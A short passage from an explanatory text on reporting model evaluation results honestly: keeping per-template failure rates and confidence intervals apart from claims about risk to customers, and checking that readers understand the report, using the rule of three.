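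The statement includes the method used to calculate the interval, the assumption behind it, and a note that the assumption is doubtful here. A technical appendix could include the rate counted by template, which is 1 in 400, with an interval from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72.

"High confidence that the risk to users is low" combines the two scales in one sentence, and the tests don't support its claim about users. The last paragraph states what the evaluator did not test and the fact needed to estimate the risk to customers. A company that knows how many of its customers have nearly full disks could then make the estimate itself.

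Some readers may still misunderstand the longer version, as the experiments with numbers suggest. The evaluator can test this by showing it to 30 people outside the team and asking them how often the model failed and whether customers should expect the same rate. If all 30 answer correctly, probably fewer than 10% of similar readers would misunderstand it, by the rule of three.
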